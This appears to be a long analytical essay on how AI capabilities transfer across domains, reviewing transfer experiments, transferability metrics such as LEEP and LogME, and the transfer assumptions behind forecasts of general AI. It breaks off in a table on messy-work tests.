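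The direction of transfer may depend on the quality of the reward. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made the models better at picking programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. Hu and colleagues also found that mathematics helped programming more consistently than the reverse, and they suggest that mathematical reasoning is more fundamental. The selection paper suggests that its own results with code were weaker because the rewards were noisier, since a buggy program can pass a short list of tests. If that is the reason, better tests might strengthen the transfer from programming.

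### Shared tools and shared subjects

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model, using only command-line data, to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The model's command-line score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for calls to outside tools.

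The developers infer that the model learned something general about how environments react. But the gains appeared within the first 10 training steps, and the model had never done this exercise before. It may have learned mainly what the exercise required, which was much the same in all four settings.

Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small controller to configure its use. For each question, the controller sets the number and arrangement of calls to the language model, the tools allowed, the limit on answer length and any added instructions. The researchers trained it on one set of questions and used it on another without further training. The last column below, calculated from their scores, gives the share of the possible gain that remained when the controller was used on the new questions.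 These shares are approximate because the researchers tested transfer on subsets of the target questions.

| Trained on → used on | Without controller | Moved controller | Controller trained on target | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic → reading with arithmetic | 36.4 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 97% |
| Reading with arithmetic → school arithmetic | 37.8 | 76.0 | 88.6 | 75% |
| School arithmetic → medical exams | 49.1 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 51% |
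| Multi-step web questions → medical exams | 49.1 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 51% |
| Assistant tasks → multi-step web questions | 10.1 | 19.0 | 34.1 | 37% |
| Multi-step web questions → assistant tasks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0% |

Taparia and colleagues measured how similar the sets of tasks were in meaning. The web questions and the assistant tasks were the most alike, at 0.93, but the controller gained nothing when it moved from the first to the second. The assistant tasks, from a benchmark called GAIA, require tools for handling images and other media that the web questions don't. The web questions and the medical exams were the least alike, at 0.76, but both rely on web search, and about half the gain carried over. The researchers conclude that shared tools and ways of working matter more than shared subject matter.

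The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A controller trained on school arithmetic did exactly as well on the medical exams as one trained on web questions, so shared web search can't fully explain that result. The failure on GAIA is the difference between solving about 2% of tasks and about 6%. The paper also calls its measure a similarity but describes it as a distance. If higher numbers mean that the questions are less alike, the result is unsurprising. Still, a forecaster judging whether an agent will cope with a new field has good reason to consider which tools the work requires as well as its subject.

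### General models in specialist fields

Developers rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models, so the evidence for those models consists of cases where a general-purpose model does well in a specialist field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's models design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. A partner company, Onava, then made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets, the usual first step towards a drug.

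In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins for five targets. Onava tested 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their intended targets. Of those 35, 18 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest, according to *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) on the Japanese site oaoage.

Specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences that fold into GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to send to the laboratory, so the 10.9% is the success rate of GPT-6.2 and those models together. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model that also designs shapes. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show precisely how far GPT-6.2 is behind RFdiffusion.

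In a second round of tests, the models rewrote the sequences of the binding loops in six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. For five antibodies already used as treatments, 66% of 272 redesigned fragments still bound. These rates are much higher partly because the models started with proteins that already worked.

On a computer benchmark for building a protein around a required piece, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence. OpenAI warned that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark material. This is less of a worry for the laboratory results, because those proteins were new.

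Robot control is even further from ordinary text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The success rate alone doesn't show how much of the skill came from the language model. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it works, and if a separately trained controller handles that, the language model only has to choose what to do next, which is much closer than balancing to the planning and tool use that language models already do. A simulator also leaves out some of the difficulties of a physical robot, as the hammering example showed.

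Both cases are good evidence that general-purpose models can do useful work in fields that used to need specialist systems. They are much weaker evidence of spillover, because OpenAI may have trained its models on protein data or on controlling robots. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking the effects of mutations on protein stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6. That gain could have come from better general reasoning or from a new collection of biology exercises.

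### When nobody outside knows the training data

Developers of the leading models publish little about their training data, so an outsider who sees a good score in an unusual field can't tell whether the skill transferred from other fields or the developer trained the model in that one. A small experiment with fully known training data shows how much this matters. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. But when given a board one move away from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then an illegal one.

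The cause was the training data. Bhatia had scrambled the training boards at random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The million training boards therefore probably included no easy ones, and almost certainly no more than one or two. Given this training data, the failure is another case of the coverage rule from the image studies. Someone who knew only the model's 99.9% score would have been baffled by the failure, or would never have thought to test for it.

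Open models partly solve this problem. The researchers in the controlled studies did not know everything in Qwen's pretraining data either, but both copies of the model had the same pretraining, so it can't explain a difference between them. But such an experiment measures only what the added training changed. If a model improves at medical questions after mathematics training, its medical knowledge still came from pretraining, and the experiment can't show how the model would do in a field missing from that pretraining. The models are also small, between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4B model took about three hours on eight processors. Companies train far larger models for far longer, and no published experiment shows whether spillover grows or shrinks at that scale.

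Held-out tests work on any model, including closed ones. The designers write new tasks after the model's training ends, or keep them private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with some of its games. This rules out memorised answers but not practice on similar tasks. Onava's 322 proteins were not in GPT-6.2's training data, but other protein biology was. Testing transfer to a whole new domain would require the developer to leave that domain out of the training data, or at least disclose how much of it the data contained. Outsiders can hold out a domain only from models they train from scratch, as Bhatia did with his puzzle.

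## Can transfer to an untested domain be predicted?

Training two copies of a model can show that a skill spread, but forecasters want to know how a model will do in a domain before anyone tests it there. Researchers have developed several methods for predicting this, but they all need data from that domain, whether labelled examples, unlabelled examples or the scores of other models.

### Rating a model on a few target examples

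Suppose a hospital has a few hundred labelled scans and a dozen pretrained models to choose from. Fine-tuning all twelve would take a lot of computation, so researchers have devised transferability scores, which rate each model by its output on the labelled scans without further training. Measures of distance between image sets need no labels, but unlike transferability scores, they don't take the model into account.

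*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that requires one pass of the model over the target examples. Suppose a developer with a model that tells cats from dogs wants to sort photographs of lynxes and wolves, and has two labelled photographs of each.

The model first labels the four photographs with its own categories. Say it gives each lynx a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and each wolf the reverse. These labels are wrong, but they may still be informative.

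The next step measures how strongly each source label z goes with each target label y:

P(y | z) = (total probability of z over images labelled y) / (total probability of z over all images)

The "cat" probabilities add up to 1.6 for the lynxes and 0.4 for the wolves, so P(lynx | cat) is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8.

The last step uses these figures to predict the target labels, and averages the logarithm of the probability given to the right one:

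LEEP = average over images of ln [ Σ_z P(y | z) × (model's probability of z) ]

For each image here, the sum is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and ln 0.68 is −0.39. A model that separated the animals perfectly would score 0, and a model that gave every image even odds would score −0.69.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the score on 200 target tasks, each using 2 to 100 of the categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small web images. The score's correlation with the model's eventual accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98. On target sets of a few hundred images or fewer, where a hospital would most want help, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.86.

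The high figures depended heavily on how the tasks were built. Telling 100 categories apart is harder than telling two apart, and LEEP tends to be lower when there are more categories. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) repeated this kind of test in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* and added a trivial baseline that only counts the categories. They measured how well each method ranked the tasks, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the list. LEEP scored 0.876 and the count scored 0.866. When every task had the same number of categories, LEEP's score fell to 0.424.

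Choosing between models is also harder than ranking tasks. Nguyen and colleagues used LEEP to compare nine networks pretrained on ImageNet. LEEP predicted their accuracy on CIFAR-100 well when the researchers retrained only the last layer, but neither it nor the competing scores did so after full fine-tuning. One likely reason is that LEEP scores the network before fine-tuning changes it.

### Later tests of transferability scores

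Many other scores followed. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021), for example, estimated how well a simple linear model could explain the target labels from the network's features. Papers disagreed about which score was best. Agostinelli and colleagues ran 715,000 variations of the usual experiment and found that the best score depended on the setup. LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of the experiments on choosing a pretraining dataset for segmentation. A variant of LEEP was best in only 4% of those, but in 73% of the experiments on choosing a network design for classification. Changing only the target dataset was often enough to reorder the scores, so a developer with a new target can't know which score to trust.

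*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) compared six transferability scores with a fixed ranking of 11 networks that ignored the target. The ranking put larger networks first and alternated between two design families. Its weighted tau averaged 0.91, against 0.57 for LogME, the best score. The 0.91 may overstate how well the ranking does, because the researchers could choose it after seeing the results. Still, much of what the scores seemed to predict was that larger networks do better. With only one network per family, every score's weighted tau fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets.

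Scores are also a poor guide to the size of the benefit. On photographs of pets, a gap of 0.09 between two networks' LogME scores could correspond to an accuracy difference of either 0.5 or 2.5 points.

Transferability scores did worse on medical images. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) used seven scores to rank pretrained networks for eight kinds of medical image, then fine-tuned every network to find the true order. The scores agreed poorly with that order, even when calculated on all the training images. With small samples, the rankings depended on which images were drawn. For breast ultrasound, with about 27 images, LogME ranked a network pretrained on blood cells best in some samples and worst in others.

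Prediction is difficult partly because the networks' true ranking is unstable. A network pretrained on colon tissue ranked second for breast ultrasound by accuracy and eleventh by AUC, on a test set of only 156 images. On the blood-cell task, every network scored above 0.99, so there was little real difference to predict. A more basic problem is that transferability scores rest on the assumption that pretraining always helps. Claßen and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't indicate negative transfer, where pretraining hurts performance.

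### Lines fitted to earlier models

Transferability scores look at one model at a time. Another approach uses the record of many earlier models. It relies on the correlation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data, which they describe with a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = b × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + c

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If the slope b is 1 and the intercept c is −0.5, a model that scores 90% on familiar data should score about 78% on the shifted data, and one that scores 95% should score about 87%. To predict a new model's result, a researcher fits b and c to the scores of earlier models tested on both datasets, then applies the fitted line to the new model's score on familiar data.

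This requires labelled examples of the shifted data, and it works only if the line exists. The correlation was weak on tissue slides and on some artificial corruptions of small images. Miller and colleagues suggest a possible explanation using a simplified model in which each category is a cloud of points. In that model, the line holds if the shift moves the clouds' centres and widens or narrows the clouds evenly in all directions, but it can break down if the shift changes their shape.

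In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimated accuracy on the target without using its labels. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires only unlabelled data. When the networks' source and target accuracies fell on a line, their rates of agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies didn't fall on a line, the agreement rates generally didn't either, which gives a forecaster some warning that the estimate may be unreliable. Of the methods here, this one needs the least from the target, but it applies only when source and target share the same categories.

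On new tasks, the relation tends to bend. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, ran more than 4,800 experiments with image networks of up to ten billion parameters. They pretrained them on very large image collections and tested them on more than 20 other tasks, mostly with a few labelled examples per category. As accuracy on the source rose, accuracy on the target levelled off, at a different point for each target. They describe the pattern with the curve

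target error = k × (source error)^α + floor

where the floor is the error that would remain if the source error reached zero. Take k = 2, α = 2 and a floor of 10%. Cutting the source error from 30% to 20% then cuts the target error by 10 points, from 28% to 18%. The next ten points on the source bring 6 points on the target, and the last ten bring only 2.

A straight line fitted to the early models in this example would badly overestimate the later models' scores on the target. The curve predicts those scores better, but k, α and the floor all have to be estimated from scores on the target. The floor is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how models better than any in the data would perform. Abnar and colleagues found cases where a network had to get worse on the source to do better on the target.

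### Predicting ability from transcripts

For language models, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests transcripts as a different source of evidence. A transcript is the record of how a model did a task, including its reasoning and tool use. Once several models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer distinguish them, but their transcripts still differ.

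The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as references for the next. They called a question easy if the three strongest references all answered it correctly, and used the remaining questions to measure each model's ability. Another language model then read pairs of correct transcripts from the easy questions and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons between two references to relate these judgments to differences in measured ability, and comparisons between a reference and a new model to place the new model on the same scale.

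The ability scale is a relative of the one behind Epoch's index. On a question with a slope of 1 that a model has an even chance of solving, and no chance of guessing, half a unit more ability raises that chance to 62%. The error measure is

error = (predicted ability − measured ability)²

averaged over models. An average error of 0.25 therefore corresponds to missing by about half a unit, and an error of 1 to missing by a whole unit. The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the references.

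Across four fields and 16 models released from mid-2025 to mid-2026, the average error was 0.26 for the judged comparisons and 1.37 for the baseline. The comparisons did predict results on harder work from results on easier work, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes new models are no better than the previous half-year's average. Most forecasters would extend the recent trend, and the study doesn't compare its method with that approach.

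The researchers also used transcripts from one field to predict ability in another. The table gives the errors.

| Ability predicted | Baseline | Same field's transcripts | Coding or cybersecurity transcripts | Mathematics transcripts | Science transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 (cybersecurity) | 2.52 | 1.59 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 (coding) | 1.16 | 0.94 |
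| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 | same field | not reported |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 | not reported | same field |

Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as those fields' own transcripts did. But mathematics and science transcripts predicted coding ability with 18 and 11 times the error of coding transcripts, respectively, and neither did significantly better than the baseline.

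The study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the kind of work. Coding and cybersecurity tasks are done in many steps with tools, so their transcripts may show more of what a model can do. The measured abilities suggest another reason, which is that models can rank differently in mathematics and coding. Among the models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest in mathematics, at 0.76, but scored −0.43 in coding. MiniMax-M1 scored 0.46 in mathematics and 0.87 in coding. A judge shown only mathematics transcripts would have put them in the wrong order for coding.

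To turn verdicts on coding transcripts into a mathematics prediction, the researchers needed the reference models' measured ability in mathematics. Only the new model was untested in mathematics, so these results don't amount to predicting an untested domain.

The method also failed on a new kind of model. When the first wave of reasoning models arrived in early 2025, judges from late 2024 placed their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The average error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models released in the same period. With the reasoning removed from the transcripts, the error was still 3.37. Over the longer record in mathematics and science, the judged comparisons failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods. In coding and cybersecurity they consistently beat it, but that record covers only two half-years.

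### Commonsense benchmarks and unseen model families

Forecasters usually have benchmark scores rather than transcripts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether scores on four popular commonsense benchmarks, and on revised versions of them, predict results on eight other tasks that seem to need common sense. These included detecting sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, tracking a character's false beliefs, and judging whether the events in a story are physically possible. The study covered 23 open models from six families, most of them from 2024 or earlier.

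The raw correlations were strong for only a few tasks, mainly those on false beliefs and physical stories. Picking models by their commonsense scores would have worked poorly for most of the others. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by an average of six places out of 23, compared with the 7.7 expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

Gevers and Daelemans tested how much of the link was specific to common sense by controlling for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science. No correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. With so few models and so many controls, the study could have missed a moderate link, so the result does not rule out a special commonsense ability.

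They then predicted each family from the other five, using the measure

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a negative R² means that guessing the average would have been better. With model size and the three other benchmarks alone, R² was −0.28 for false beliefs and 0.04 for physical stories. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48 and 0.45. R² reached 0.24 for presupposition, which tests the unstated assumptions in a sentence. For sarcasm and for reading a speaker's emotions, every prediction was worse than guessing the average. So benchmark scores helped predict results for model families left out of the fitting, but only on some tasks, and nobody could have identified those tasks from their labels. Overall, benchmarks about social situations or physical events predicted tasks of the same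 kind no better than other tasks.

Shared format may explain some of the links between domains. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks. Models' results on a history test agreed more closely with their results on a chemistry test from the same exam than with their results on a history test from elsewhere. A forecaster who checks a prediction only on tests in a single format will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy. The paper also measured overlap by how well models predict selected pieces of ordinary text, and coding was the skill least connected to the others on this measure. That fits the failure of mathematics and science transcripts to predict coding.

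### How far ahead and how far afield

| Method | What it needs from the target | Widest change of domain shown | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability scores | Labelled examples | New image datasets, unreliably | Ranks existing models only |
| Accuracy line | Earlier models' results, or unlabelled data | Same categories in new conditions | Fitted afterwards |
| Levelling-off curve | Earlier models' results | New image-recognition tasks | Fitted afterwards |
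| Transcript comparisons | Earlier models' measured ability | Coding to mathematics and science | Half a year, less reliably beyond |
| Commonsense benchmarks | Other model families' results | Three of eight language tasks | Not tested by date |

The transcript study is the only one of these that tested predictions forward in time, and its errors grew quickly as the reference models got older. For science ability in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025 and 0.47 with those from early 2025. Simply averaging the late-2025 models gave an error of 0.45, so using reference data half a year newer reduced the error about as much as judging the transcripts did. With reference models from 2023, the error was 10.39.

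The best-supported cross-domain predictions are for a new model in a field where researchers have already measured its predecessors. Prediction without labels has worked for familiar categories under new conditions, and prediction between coding and mathematics has worked in only one direction. None of these methods has predicted results in a new field where the forecaster had no data.

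## What have forecasts of general AI assumed about transfer?

Forecasts of general AI have to predict results in fields nobody has tested, which none of the methods in the last section has managed. Each forecast therefore uses a measured result in place of an unmeasured one. This step can be hard to find because forecasters put most of their work into the measured trend.

Some older forecasts were based on the human brain and did not compare fields. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several of them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a system like a brain and got a median date of 2050. These forecasts assume that a machine with enough computing power will acquire the brain's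 whole range of skills, and the brain is their only example of this happening.

Another method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025. If it grows 4.1-fold annually, it will reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. This assumes that industries that hardly use AI today will buy it as readily as its current customers do.

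Expert surveys contain the step too. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that the respondents did not reason consistently from tasks to jobs.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Neural networks had improved rapidly on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. His forecast assumed that this progress would extend to reading scans, and that a system that could read scans could do a radiologist's job.

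The first step held up fairly well. Image models learned to read several kinds of scan about as accurately as specialists, though they often lose some accuracy at a new hospital. The second step failed. Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts that year. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

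Radiologists also do a lot besides reading images. Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, timed radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. If software interpreted all the images instantly and the other work per patient stayed the same, the same staff could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as many patients. A hospital with a growing number of scans could use that extra capacity without dismissing anyone.

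So progress on one task was a poor guide to the future of the whole job. The case is weaker evidence about the generality of AI, because the systems Hinton had in mind each did one task, while today's general models can also draft reports and discuss a patient's history. Employment is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do, since making scans cheaper to read can increase demand for them.

The same inference is still in use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), part of a website that tracks predictions about AI, links new evidence to Hinton's claim. In October 2026 it added a report that Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator does better than doctors on hard diagnostic cases. Diagnosis is a broader skill than spotting a tumour on a scan, but a forecaster would still have to infer how well the system would do a doctor's whole job from how well it handles difficult cases.

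### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Forecasters can also go wrong by treating a current failure, such as language models' failure to learn unfamiliar games, as a lasting limit. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, which come without instructions, and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

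The score depends on how many moves a player needs, so blind trial and error can't explain the result. The model efficiently worked out rules nobody had given it, a kind of generality the radiology systems never had.

The source of the improvement is much less clear. The games are small programs that can check a player's success automatically, so a developer could build thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The rise therefore fits either of Epoch AI's explanations for scores that rise together, a single broad ability or separate investment in each skill. The March scores may be better evidence of how models handle something truly new, because developers had not yet had time to study the format. The next unfamiliar test will be informative for the same reason if researchers run it on existing models the day it appears.

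The 30-point difference between the two setups also matters to a forecaster, because a prediction that "models will solve ARC-AGI-3" could be right under one and wrong under the other. The standard setup is the same for every model, while the adapted one is closer to what a customer with good engineers might achieve.

Most recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and so was Todd himself. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

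*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. Both reviews could score only predictions about measured outcomes, so a good record in either doesn't show that a forecaster is right about untested fields.

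### From automated AI research to everything else

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

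The AI Futures Project's model defines "virtually all," a phrase that a reader of an earlier forecast told the group had no clear meaning. The system must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The forecast therefore excludes surgery, plumbing and other physical work.

Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even at its most aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They also extrapolated several other trends, including how much faster staff say AI makes them and the share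 of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The resulting dates for the superhuman researcher run from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of these trends concern AI research, and none covers law, management or teaching.

The group's underlying model has two steps that involve transfer. The first goes from writing code to what it calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Wiblin (2026) describes some evidence on this step in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's forecasting evidence for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In a test at Anthropic, the company's Mythos model suggested a better direction 64% of the time when researchers believed they had taken a wrong one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. Another AI system judged the suggestions.

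The forecast is sensitive to how fast this skill improves. Lifland sets the rate at 2.1, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo sets it at 3.0. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's, with everything else the same, lengthens the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, splits the skill in two. The first part is judging which small experiments will still work at full scale, which a company can check quickly. The second is judging whether the thing being measured has real value, which is hard to check. The post keeps the original rate of improvement for the first part and cuts it to a sixth for the second, which moves the arrival of expert-level AI from June 2027 to February 2029. The delay is only 20 months because faster research continues to compound.

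The second step goes from AI research to nearly all other remote work. The AI Futures Project's own description of its model calls this conversion "very rough". A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it:

P(expert-level at nearly everything by the end of 2027) = P(superhuman researcher by then) × P(expert-level at nearly everything by then, given a superhuman researcher)

If the chance of the superhuman researcher is 75%, one reading of "likely", then the last factor must be between 47% and 87% for the total to be 35% to 65%. Someone who accepted all the evidence about Anthropic but put that factor at 20% would get a total of 15%.

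Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointing out that people with longer timelines usually argue that broad ability will have to wait for data from other fields, and that METR's report has no bearing on that argument. He also doubts the estimate for AI research. Researchers who become more productive with AI will get more computing power for experiments, and in a model he borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of returning to GPT-5.2, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only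 about 1.3 times, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

Forecasters could look for evidence on the second step before a superhuman researcher exists. If the acceleration at Anthropic is general, its models should also be improving about twice as fast as before in fields the company has not targeted. If scores in those fields stayed on their old trend while scores in programming and AI research rose faster, that would count against the forecast.

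The group can reasonably reply that its forecast doesn't require today's programming skill to spread to other domains by itself, because automated researchers would look for new methods that learn from less data. In December 2025 Kokotajlo named data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning while in use) as the two most plausible limits of current systems. He expected automated research to bring breakthroughs on such problems soon after it took off. On this view, a weak transfer slope in 2026 is compatible with broad ability in 2027. But until research is automated, measurements of transfer can do little to confirm or refute the forecast.

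The group's dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025 Lifland's median for full automation of coding, a milestone before the superhuman researcher, was mid-2032, partly because of possible data bottlenecks that the model leaves out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in extrapolating from METR's measure of the length of coding tasks, including doubt about what task length would amount to full automation. They added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. Better measures of coding make the forecast of coding automation more reliable, but they don't help predict the step from coding to other work.

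### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as a transformative technology. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a machine can verify and open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

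Their evidence comes from an experiment on AI research, the field where the AI Futures Project expects the fastest progress. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions and wrote up the results, but expert reviewers rejected both papers. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that tests with verifiable answers overstate how close AI is to automating research. Two papers are a small sample, however, and extending the result to open-ended work in other professions requires a separate inference. The experiment also measures the gap at only one date, so it can't show that the gap is growing. That would take measurements from at least two dates on a comparable scale.

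Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If the acceptance rate for the agents' papers rises about as fast as benchmark scores, the claim about the chasm will be much weaker, especially if the improvement follows training on checkable tasks alone.

Even then, they could defend their forecast of slow effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Better performance on open-ended research would not shorten a trial. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis and ask how institutions could test drugs faster. But this defence concerns how society uses a capability, so it would not be evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast of the capability itself.

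### Work that is hard to simulate

Lee makes a similar forecast for a different reason. He doesn't expect AI to disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028 as it has programming, though many people do. Programming and mathematics improved so fast, he argues, because their sim-to-real gaps, the differences between simulated training and real use, are small. In mathematics, a computer can check any proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself, and those skills carried over to games against people. Lawyers, architects and salespeople deal with other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate nearly as well.

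This argument reasons by analogy from robots to office work. The pattern of progress across fields supports the analogy. Wiblin reports that METR and many others consider the density of feedback, meaning how often a system learns whether it is succeeding, the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. But nobody has measured the sim-to-real gap for tasks such as negotiating a contract. Models can also learn without simulation, as language models did when they acquired a good deal of legal and medical knowledge by reading.

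Lee says robotics companies can also pay people to produce training data, or deploy an imperfect system and let it learn from its mistakes, but both are slower and more expensive than simulation. Learning from deployment may be faster for language models than he suggests, because customers already use them on a huge scale. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Wiblin. However, much of that use is programming, and a company often can't tell whether a piece of advice turned out well.

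If further training on only programming and mathematics made a model much better at dealing with real clients, that would be strong evidence against Lee. The published experiments show little sign of this so far. Mathematics training improved a small model's answers to open-ended requests, but much less than chat training did. These results come from small models, though. Lee could also argue that even those requests leave out the hard part of dealing with clients, since the person who made the request never replies, changes their mind or loses patience.

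### Cafés, shops and messy work

In a review recorded in July 2026, Wiblin treats the gap between clean and messy work as an open question. He collected the best evidence he could find on messy work, some of it from unusual experiments.

| Test | What the AI does | Result by July 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time | The best models beat people about 40% of the time in September 2025 |
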